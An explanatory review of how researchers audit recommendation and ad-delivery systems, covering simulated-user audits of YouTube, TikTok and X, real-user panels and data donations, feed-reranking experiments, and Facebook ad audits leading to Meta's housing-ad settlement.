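In an invented example, if the real person's videos averaged 0.20 and the rule-follower's averaged 0.15, preference would be the gap between them, 0.05. A negative gap would mean that the algorithm had led the account to more partisan videos than the person would have chosen. The gap was positive for all three rules. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for the sidebar, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. The gap was larger for people who watched more far-right videos. On average, following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan viewing than these people's own choices did.

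In a second experiment, simulated users copied a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The two teams' findings are more compatible than they look. Haroon and colleagues measured what YouTube recommends to accounts that have watched only one kind of politics, and those recommendations were also less one-sided than the videos the accounts had watched. A far-right viewer can get mostly right-wing recommendations that are still, on the whole, more moderate than what they already watch. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users always followed the recommendations, which real people do not.

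The counterfactual design has weaknesses of its own. The real histories probably include clicks on earlier YouTube recommendations, so the subtraction may count some of the algorithm's past influence as users' taste. The researchers replayed months of viewing in two or three days, and their records covered only desktop computers. They also scored whole channels, not individual videos.

Their result also applies only to a particular period. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The early accusations might have been right about the older system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that testing this would require recreating YouTube as it was before the change, which they believe is impossible.

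### Repeating the TikTok audits

Researchers seldom rerun each other's feed audits because doing so takes a lot of work. The most thorough attempt, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), took five months and about nine person-months of work. The team set out to repeat studies of which actions influence the For You page most. The main study, by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, was more than three and a half years old when the team collected new data in January and February 2025.

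Missing material caused part of the difficulty. The published code for Boeker and Urman's audit lacked essential parts, including the structure of its database, which the team had to reconstruct. The code for a second audit was no longer at the address given in the paper. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and the code sometimes contradicted the text. One original script had accounts look for videos about a sports event that was long over.

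TikTok had changed too. About one in four videos was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and a script written for the old feed could not handle them. The code of its web pages also changed several times while the team was working, and differed between countries.

The team ended up writing its own version of the audit. It ran accounts in pairs, and each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart. The two accounts in a pair behaved the same way except for one action. For example, one might watch videos about food, gaming or pets for longer, like those videos, or follow a few random creators. The table compares the results with those of the earlier audits.

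| | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of two identical accounts | 35% | About 10% |
| Strongest signal to the algorithm | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little gain beyond 75% of the video's length | Clear gain at four times the video's length |
| Share of videos that match the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

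The first row matters most for planning an audit because the drop in similarity means a higher noise floor, which can hide smaller effects.

The size of that drop is uncertain. The 10% measures shared hashtags, not shared videos, so it depends heavily on how creators tag their work. Similarity also varied within the study. In the location tests, identical accounts in the United States had a similarity of 25% to 38%, a range that includes the old figure.

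Some of the results reversed when the team changed the measure. A feed tailored to one person should contain more niche material, so a fall in the videos' popularity over time can indicate personalisation. Liking and following at random had a strong effect by this measure, with average popularity falling by 67% for those accounts and 18% for their controls. Watching random videos for longer seemed to have the opposite effect, with a fall of only 2% against 38% for the controls.

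When the team compared hashtags instead, watching was the strongest signal. It made an account's feed less like its control's, while random liking made the two feeds more alike. The changes from watching were small, at 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points, and the team ran most of its scenarios only once.

The team then checked what TikTok had recorded. European data protection law lets users request the data a company holds about them, so the researchers asked for their simulated users' records. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, but those made in the phone app appeared as expected.

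This weakens the finding that watching now counts for more than following. TikTok's algorithm may never have received the follows, so the audit may have compared watching with an action that had no effect. It is also unclear whether the website recorded follows during the earlier audits. Boeker and Urman had also used the website, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a new method for auditing the phone app, partly because earlier studies had mainly covered the web version.

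The earlier audits had faults too. According to Mosnar and colleagues, some scripts played a smaller share of each video the account was supposed to like than of other videos. This gave the algorithm the opposite of the signal the researchers intended, and could explain why watching a video had seemed to be a weak signal.

The share of videos that matched an account's interests did stay within the earlier range, although the two teams measured it differently. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their scenarios with new accounts a short time later, they found no significant differences. Their results were stable over weeks, at least for those scenarios, so chance alone is less likely to explain the contrast with the earlier audits.

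### New content, a new algorithm or a new method

Mosnar and colleagues could not determine why their results differed from the earlier ones. The difference may have come from changes in the videos people were uploading, a change to TikTok's algorithm, or the new script and measures. The earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts received, so nobody could apply the new measures to the old feeds to see whether the difference remained.

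Audits of political videos on TikTok have also reached different results. Ibrahim and colleagues found a skew towards Republican content in 2024. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, and found that the feeds of accounts interested in US politics drifted towards left-leaning videos. These results alone do not show that TikTok reversed its algorithm.

Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the difference. In 2024 the skew came mostly from attacks on Democrats, who then held the White House, and by September 2025 a Republican was president. An algorithm that promoted attacks on whoever was in power would have produced both results without changing, though neither team tested this. The teams also used different methods. One used phones and had its accounts only watch videos, while the other used the website and had its accounts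 like and bookmark videos too.

Pecher and colleagues also ran the same test on other topics. Accounts interested in vaccines or climate change saw a growing share of neutral cooking videos in place of polarising ones, while US politics kept a strong presence. A general change in how TikTok handles controversial subjects would probably have affected all of these topics similarly. US politics therefore seems to have been different in some way, but the test doesn't show whether the cause was the supply of videos or a special rule.

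Findings about X, formerly Twitter, have been more consistent. Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, studied the 2022 US midterm elections with simulated users, and another team ran 120 simulated users during the 2024 presidential election. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the first study found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors, and the second found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them. Grabowicz (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, reports that the default feed showed more content from the far-right party AfD than from any other party. The skew favoured the right in all three audits, but they used different designs in two countries,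 so they provide little evidence about whether it grew or shrank.

Twitter users could also switch to a newest-first feed, which gave researchers a way to separate the effect of ranking from that of content. Both feeds reflect the same day's events, so the news alone is less likely to explain a difference between them. Efstratiou and colleagues compared pairs of these feeds collected from real users in February 2023 and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed. The gain disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether the platform's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to it or retweeted it. The algorithm could therefore favour the right without using anyone's politics as an input.

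Ibrahim and colleagues had no such baseline for TikTok's For You page, so they tried to calculate one. They built 48 models of what their accounts would have seen if TikTok had promoted videos based only on public metrics such as likes, plays and follower counts. The actual skew was considerably larger than the models predicted. But TikTok also has engagement data that it does not publish, and the researchers concluded they could not tell whether the skew was caused by the algorithm, the supply of videos or something else.

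Repeating an audit often makes it easier to rule out some explanations for a change in a feed. If a feed changes abruptly in a quiet week, it is more likely that the company changed something, while a gradual shift during an election campaign could easily come from the videos themselves. Haroon and colleagues set up a website for this purpose, to publish YouTube's daily recommendations to left, moderate and right simulated users. But even a long series of audits can be ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the same starting channels and procedure for 27 weeks, and the feeds of both Democratic and Republican accounts became more partisan. They could not establish whether TikTok had changed anything or whether its users had changed their behavior as the election approached.

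## What did panels of real users show that simulated users could not?

Feed audits disagreed partly because researchers had to invent a history for each simulated user. Mosnar and colleagues say this scripted behaviour is often artificial and less varied than real people's. Recruiting a panel of real users avoids this problem, but researchers then no longer control what anyone searches for, watches or likes.

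### Three ways to collect from real people

The simplest tool is a browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to Chrome or Firefox. It can save each page as the volunteer sees it, and some extensions also log which links the volunteer opens. The Markup, an American news organisation, built a desktop application instead. Each participant signed in to Facebook once, in a browser that the application controlled, and the application then visited Facebook automatically.

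Researchers can also ask people to request their data under European data protection law and donate the resulting data export. Companies have a month to comply.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Pages the person saw during ordinary use, sometimes with clicks | Use of phone apps |
| Application with its own browser | What a service shows that person's account at set times | Use of phone apps, and what the person looked at or clicked |
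| Data export | Activity the company has stored, including activity in phone apps and from before the study | Items the service offered but the person never opened, and anything the company leaves out |

Exports are the only one of these methods that covers phone apps, which makes them valuable for studying TikTok. According to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), users request the file in the app's settings and wait a few days. The file lists the videos they watched, when they started each one, and their likes, searches, comments and private messages. TikTok plays one video after another, so the viewing history is close to a record of the feed, whereas a YouTube history leaves out the homepage videos that the person ignored.

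Companies also differ in what they put in the file. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found that YouTube supplied a user's entire watch history, TikTok about six months and Instagram at most two weeks. TikTok did not mark advertisements, so an auditor could mistake a paid video for a recommendation.

Karnam and colleagues tested the accuracy of the exports by having simulated users browse the three platforms for a month and comparing their own logs with the exports. TikTok's exports were complete and correct, while Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. However, Mosnar and colleagues found that likes and follows were missing from TikTok's exports for accounts that used only the website. An auditor therefore needs to check the exports for the kind of account and activity that a study relies on.

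### What Google showed people and what they chose

A simulated user has no preferences, so it cannot show how far a person's one-sided news diet is their own choice. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied this with a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US election campaigns, in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. The version *Nature* published in 2023 covered 102,114 pages of search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 pages from 418 people in 2020, according to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023).

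The team separated three things:

- **Exposure** is the set of links that Google displayed on the first page of results.
- **Follows** are the links a person visited within a minute of seeing those results.
- **Overall engagement** is everything the person visited on the web, whether or not it came from a search.

The extension saved a copy of each results page to measure exposure and read the browser's history to measure overall engagement. In 2018, the team measured follows with the activity log in each person's Google account. Google then changed that log, so in 2020 the extension recorded which browser tab was active instead.

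The researchers scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only registered Democrats) to +1 (only registered Republicans). People pay more attention to the top of a results page, so the score for a page gave more weight to higher results. If the news sites on a page have scores s₁ to sᵣ from top to bottom, the calculation is:

B(i) = (s₁ + … + sᵢ) / i

page score = (B(1) + … + B(r)) / r

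Suppose three sites score 0.6, 0 and −0.6, in that order. The running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, whose average, 0.3, is the page's score. Reversing the order changes the score to −0.3, although a plain average of the three sites would be 0 in both cases.

The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 |
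| Follows | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Partisans saw fairly similar news on Google but differed more in which results they opened, and most in what they read across the web. In 2020, the gap in what they read across the web was as large as the gap between the partisanship scores of Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right.

Google may not have caused even the small gap in exposure, which largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's demographic traits and the words in their searches. An audit with simulated users cannot detect the effect of people's own choice of search words, because researchers write the queries and give every account the same ones.

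The panel also addresses a weakness in the study by Hannák and colleagues, whose simulated users had histories of only about a month. Robertson and colleagues observed people's own browsers and still found little sign that Google sorted news by party. Christo Wilson, who worked on both studies, told Stening that the new result was the latest version of a finding that went back to 2013.

Data from real users also showed that about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites in each year. Simulated users could not have shown this, because the researchers would have had to choose those users' reading habits.

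The evidence against personalisation is weaker than if two accounts had run the same query at once. Participants searched for different things at different times, so the team had to adjust for their queries statistically, which is less reliable. The team also scored whole sites, so it would have missed any tendency to show Democrats and Republicans different articles from the same newspaper.

The table also does not show that partisan reading declined between 2018 and 2020. In the second wave, the team recruited through a different company and changed some of its measures, and either change could have affected the gap.

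### Citizen Browser and RegretsReporter

For The Markup's Citizen Browser project, a survey company offered to pay a nationally representative sample of American adults to take part (*How We Built a Facebook Inspector*, 2021). About 95% of those approached did not join. Some lacked a suitable computer or did not use Facebook enough, and others did not trust the software. The panel started with more than 1,000 people and had grown to more than 2,200 when The Markup analysed coverage of the January 2021 Capitol riot.

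The application saved each participant's Facebook homepage and group suggestion pages one to three times a day. Facebook had promised Congress that it would stop recommending political groups around the 2020 election. The Markup found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel in December were political. Trump voters received recommendations for partisan groups most often, including some that discussed conspiracy theories and violence against officials.

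The panel was not representative. Only 28% of its members had voted for Trump, compared with 47% of voters nationally, and it had too few Hispanic members. This hardly weakens the main result, because Facebook had promised to stop these recommendations and even a skewed panel can show that they continued. The imbalance matters more for estimates of how many Americans saw such groups. A simulated user with no friends or groups might never have received the recommendations.

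The Markup could not tell why Facebook recommended any particular group, because the application did not record what people did on Facebook. Trump voters may have received more partisan suggestions because of the groups they already belonged to, or because of something else in their history.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked its volunteers to judge videos as well as share data. Its RegretsReporter extension let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 filed a report. They filed 3,362 reports, 71% of which concerned videos that YouTube had recommended.

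Mozilla also quotes a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time. Recommended videos could therefore make up about 71% of the reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

The rate of reports per video watched is more useful. Mozilla could calculate it because the extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who never filed a report. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is better evidence of a problem with the recommendations, though people may also be less inclined to regret a video they searched for.

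### Reordering a live feed

Researchers cannot easily tell from observation alone how a feed affects the people who read it. If users who see many hostile political posts also dislike the other party, the posts may have caused the dislike, or the feed may have shown them such posts because of what they read and liked. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users.

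Researchers can experiment with the order of users' feeds without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that a browser extension can intercept the data that fills a feed before the page displays it. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them, and the browser shows the new order.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it had at least four of these.

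Participants used X normally for three days, followed by seven days of the intervention. In one experiment, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half of the participants. In the other, it inserted such posts at random positions for half of that experiment's participants. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the inserted posts from other participants' feeds. Everyone else saw an unaltered feed, with the same delay of about three seconds when it first loaded.

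The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their controls, people who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers compare the size of these changes to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties.

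Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of all participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X.

A simulated user could not have provided any of these results, because it has no feelings to measure. But the experiment did not measure how much X's algorithm promotes hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm probably does promote them, since political posts attract more engagement than other posts and ranking systems favour engagement. Their data only partly support this argument, because the polarising posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. A comparison with a newest-first feed would test the suggestion more directly.

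### Self-selection, dropout and consent

Panels lose people at every stage. Two companies recruited participants for Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Of the 5,626 people who began screening, 1,256 finished the study. Many of the others were on phones or unsupported browsers. The team also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, which removed about a quarter of those it screened. Of those who enrolled, 69% from one company finished, compared with 90% from the other, which had recruited desktop users and warned them they would have to install software.

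Dropout does less harm to an experiment than to an observational panel. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that people with altered feeds dropped out at a different rate from people with unaltered ones, so the comparison between the groups remained fair. But the result may not apply to people who use X on a phone or refuse to install research software.

An observational panel has no control group, so its results can be biased by who drops out. In 2020, Robertson and colleagues discarded the search results of 182 participants who had provided less than ten days of data. These participants had probably removed the extension soon after installing it. People who used the web more, or worried less about privacy, may have been more likely to stay.

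Turnover also complicates comparisons over time. The Markup kept replacing people who left Citizen Browser, so what the panel saw could have changed because its members did. A simulated user can repeat the same script every week, although the platform may respond to it differently.

Consent is a separate problem, because a Facebook feed also contains the words and photographs of friends who never agreed to take part. The Markup's software automatically removed names, comments and photographs before any journalist saw the data, and deleted the original files after a month. It kept only material such as advertisements, public posts, shared links and recommended groups. This protected participants' friends, but it prevented the project from studying much of an ordinary feed. TikTok exports raise a similar problem because they include private messages from other people, and panels that collect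 conversations with chatbots would raise one too.

Privacy can also make a finding harder to check. Robertson and colleagues could share only aggregate data, so other researchers cannot reanalyse each person's search results with a new measure. Platforms may also object to a panel even when its participants have consented. Facebook demanded an end to New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected ads through volunteers' browsers, and later disabled the researchers' accounts.

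Researchers who alter feeds are also responsible if participants miss posts they would have wanted to see. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts but removed none, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

### Combining panels with simulated users

A well-recruited panel can show how common something is among real users, because its members' histories and habits roughly match those of users overall. Because members differ in many ways at once, it is hard to tell why two of them saw different things. Simulated users that differ in a single trait can isolate a cause, but they do not show how many real people have that trait or behave as the simulated users are scripted to.

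Some studies use simulated users as a baseline for real ones. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed data exports from 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views. The study counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the person had done before, for example if it shared a hashtag with a video they had recently liked. By this measure, TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos people saw.

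Two videos can share a hashtag by chance, so the team compared the real histories with random ones and with five simulated users. One simulated user skipped every video, another watched every video to the end, and the other three mixed watching with skipping, liking or following at random.

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded from histories donated by TikTok users that likes and follows drove personalisation most. Mosnar and colleagues later found that watching mattered more, but TikTok may never have registered the follows that their simulated users made on its website. The donated histories came from real accounts, which gives some reason to doubt the later result. But they cannot show which signal mattered more, because people like videos about subjects they already enjoy, and TikTok could have learned those interests from their viewing alone. The algorithm may also have changed between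 the two studies.

Another design runs a scripted test inside real people's browsers. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), a browser extension recorded participants' browsing and ran searches in the background once a week on Google, YouTube and Twitter. It also saved the front pages of YouTube, Twitter and Google News. If every browser runs the same search, differences in the results cannot come from how people worded their searches, and the accounts still have real histories, which a new simulated user lacks.

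Efstratiou and colleagues analysed Twitter data with a similar control, because each of 806 participants supplied a ranked feed and a newest-first feed from the same time. Only 188 participants (23%) leaned right, so for the main comparisons the researchers matched them with 188 left-leaning participants of similar age, education, income and other traits. Elon Musk's posts appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179.

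## How did researchers audit ad delivery by buying ads?

Latanya Sweeney could not explain the racial pattern in Google's arrest-record ads because other companies had placed them, and she did not know what instructions those companies had given Google. Panels and simulated users have the same problem, because they record an ad only after the advertiser and the platform have both made their choices. Researchers who buy their own ads know which audience they asked for, and the platform reports who saw the ad.

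### From the target audience to the people who see the ad

An advertiser on Facebook supplies a picture and text, sets a budget and selects an audience, which could be every adult in the United States or a list of named people. The budget usually covers only a small part of that audience, and Facebook's delivery software chooses which members see the ad.

Journalists and regulators first looked at how advertisers chose their audiences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, pointed out that such limits don't address how Facebook delivers ads. The limits may even give delivery more influence, because an advertiser who cannot narrow the audience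 leaves Facebook more choice over who sees the ad.

Facebook makes that choice through an auction. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it compares the ads whose audiences include that user and picks the one with the highest "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

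The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking a link. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Facebook bid for them, so the company controls all three terms. In 2019 it also gave each ad a relevance score from 1 to 10, based on the reaction it expected from the target audience. A higher score made the ad cheaper to deliver.

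Suppose a job ad has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01. Facebook predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click on it and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The ad's total value is 0.07 for the man and 0.03 for the woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.05 for each of them, the man sees the job ad and the woman does not, although the employer targeted both.

Prices can have the same effect even if the predictions are equal. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, a campaign with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women and reach mostly men. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested this explanation after their ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click.

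### How the budget and the picture changed the audience

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to separate these causes. They first ran the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people who saw the ad fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach. In each later experiment, the team gave all the ads the same budget and ran them at the same time so that they faced the same competition.

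The content of the ad mattered much more. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female, though the researchers had not targeted either ad by gender. When they reduced both ads to a link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the large gap.

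Facebook could have learned from the first few clicks that men liked one picture and women the other, or its software could have classified the pictures before anyone saw them. Two observations suggested the second explanation. The gap between the male and female shares of the audience was there from the start of each campaign. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the shares reversed within an hour, even though the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

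To test this more directly, the researchers took five photographs likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares to people, but the files still contained the full image data. The researchers then ran ads with the ten visible pictures, the ten invisible copies and five truly blank images, all with identical text and links.

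Facebook still delivered the invisible pictures to different audiences. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was about 58% male for the masculine pictures and about 44% male for the feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted differently to white squares, so an automated classifier must have read the image files and influenced who saw the ads. The visible versions had almost the same split, which suggests that people's reactions added little to the skew for these pictures. Ali and colleagues could not tell how the classifier worked.

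### Job and housing ads

The legal questions concern ads for jobs, housing and credit, where US law prohibits discrimination. The team advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and linked every ad to real vacancies. All the ads had the same target audience. But the lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black.

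Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers inferred race from location. North Carolina publishes its voter records, including each voter's name, address and race. The team uploaded a list of white voters from one group of regions, such as Raleigh-Durham, and Black voters from another, such as Charlotte. When Facebook reported an impression (one display of an ad) in Raleigh-Durham, the viewer was presumably white. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, so the team could not infer their race.

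With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one, since people in Charlotte might be more interested in some jobs. The researchers ran all the housing ads twice, swapping the regions the second time, and still found audiences that ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. They did not swap the regions for the job ads, so the racial figures for jobs are less certain than the gender figures.

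Ali and colleagues limited their claims to how Facebook delivered the ads they bought, which may not be typical of all ads for lumber workers. They called the differences in delivery "skew" and left it to lawyers to decide whether the skew amounted to discrimination.

### Ruling out differences in qualifications

A platform could defend such a skew by arguing that more men are qualified for lumber work, and US employment law allows employers to prefer qualified candidates. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements at employers or in industries whose workforces differ in gender. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart takes much the same skills, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women.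 If a platform shows the Instacart ad to a higher proportion of women than the Domino's ad, qualifications are unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three different audiences for each. The table gives the number of trials with a statistically significant skew.

| Pair of jobs | Facebook, aiming for applications | Facebook, aiming for reach | LinkedIn, aiming for applications |
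|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at Domino's or Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer at Nvidia or Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate at a car dealer or a jeweller | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The "reach" column shows the results when the advertiser asked Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible. Employers usually ask for as many applicants as possible instead, which leads Facebook to look for people likely to click. The skew was smaller with the reach setting but did not go away, so Facebook could not defend all of it as following employers' instructions.

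LinkedIn's result is less conclusive than the table makes it look. To decide whether two audiences differed, Imana and colleagues calculated:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, p is the share in both together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 233 of 474 impressions for Domino's (49.2%) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54.5%), which gives a Z of about 1.6. The difference is in the direction a biased algorithm would produce, but in a sample this small, a difference of five percentage points could be due to chance.

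LinkedIn also gave no breakdown by gender, so the team had to infer gender from the viewer's county, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race. LinkedIn hides the location when an ad reaches two people or fewer in a county, which removed 31% to 44% of the impressions in one set of trials. The single significant LinkedIn result barely passed the threshold, and nine independent tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. The audit therefore gives strong evidence of a skew on Facebook but no good evidence of one on LinkedIn, though it could have missed a small skew there.

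### The settlement with Meta

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of housing discrimination in March 2019, days before Ali and colleagues released the first version of their audit. The audit supplied evidence about ad delivery when Facebook was saying that the department had none, though it did not start the case. The case later passed to the Justice Department, which sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in June 2022 and settled the same day. The suit was the Justice Department's first over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022).

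Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook had changed its targeting tools after a 2019 settlement, but an outside audit led by Piotr Sapiezynski, one of Ali's co-authors, had found that Special Ad Audience still produced demographically biased audiences.

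The largest change was to ad delivery. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which is designed to make the mix of people who see a housing ad match the mix of people who were eligible to see it. While an ad is running, VRS measures its audience by gender and estimated race, and raises or lowers the bids for particular users to correct any imbalance. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

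The settlement's measure of the imbalance is called variance, but it is unrelated to variance in statistics. For each group g, the eligible ratio E is the group's share of all ad impressions that the target audience received on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio D is the group's share of the impressions for this ad.

variance = ½ × Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

For example, if men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and 40% of the ad's impressions went to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would remove the imbalance. The settlement requires a set percentage of housing ads, not all of them, to stay within a variance limit.

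| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets these targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Meta gives Guidehouse aggregate figures for its housing ads. The firm recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no ads of its own, so its ability to check Meta's figures is limited.

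### What the settlement's measure missed

Three years after the settlement, Imana and colleagues examined its terms and the system. They found that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads.

The measure counts impressions, not people. If the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, an ad that Facebook shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

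It also gives every ad above the threshold the same weight, so an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and nothing prevents Meta from choosing the biggest ones. Using nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion total impressions, the researchers estimated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of impressions, though housing ads may vary less in size. They had no evidence that Meta was doing this, but Guidehouse's calculation would not reveal it.

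The measure also doesn't require the total audience to stay the same size. A platform can remove a gap between two groups by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that was seeing it more, without showing it to any more people in the other. The researchers call this levelling down.

### Testing the fix with paired ads

To find out what VRS did in practice, the researchers ran the same ads with and without it. They chose ads unrelated to housing, such as ads for a hair product, golf and university courses, and ran one copy of each normally and one labelled as housing. They inferred from public statements that this label switches VRS on. They did not use real housing ads because Meta requires the label on those and might have rejected the unlabelled copies. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the team ran 36 pairs, half to measure gender and half to measure race.

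VRS did what the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less room for improvement.

The check is partly circular. Only Meta knows the true eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with VRS, and those audiences will tend to be close to their own average. Still, the ads were for quite different products, and VRS brought their audiences to a similar racial mix, as it should if it works.

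The side effects do not depend on that estimate. On average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. VRS apparently made the audience more balanced partly by showing the ads to fewer people. For the hair product, which normally reached mostly Black women, four of six comparisons showed levelling down, meaning that both groups saw the ad less often. To keep the two copies of each ad from bidding against each other, the team ran them on separate but similar audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed somewhat between the copies.

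To see whether this loss was unavoidable, the researchers tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they do not know the race of their audience, but the researchers point out that Meta already estimates race for VRS.

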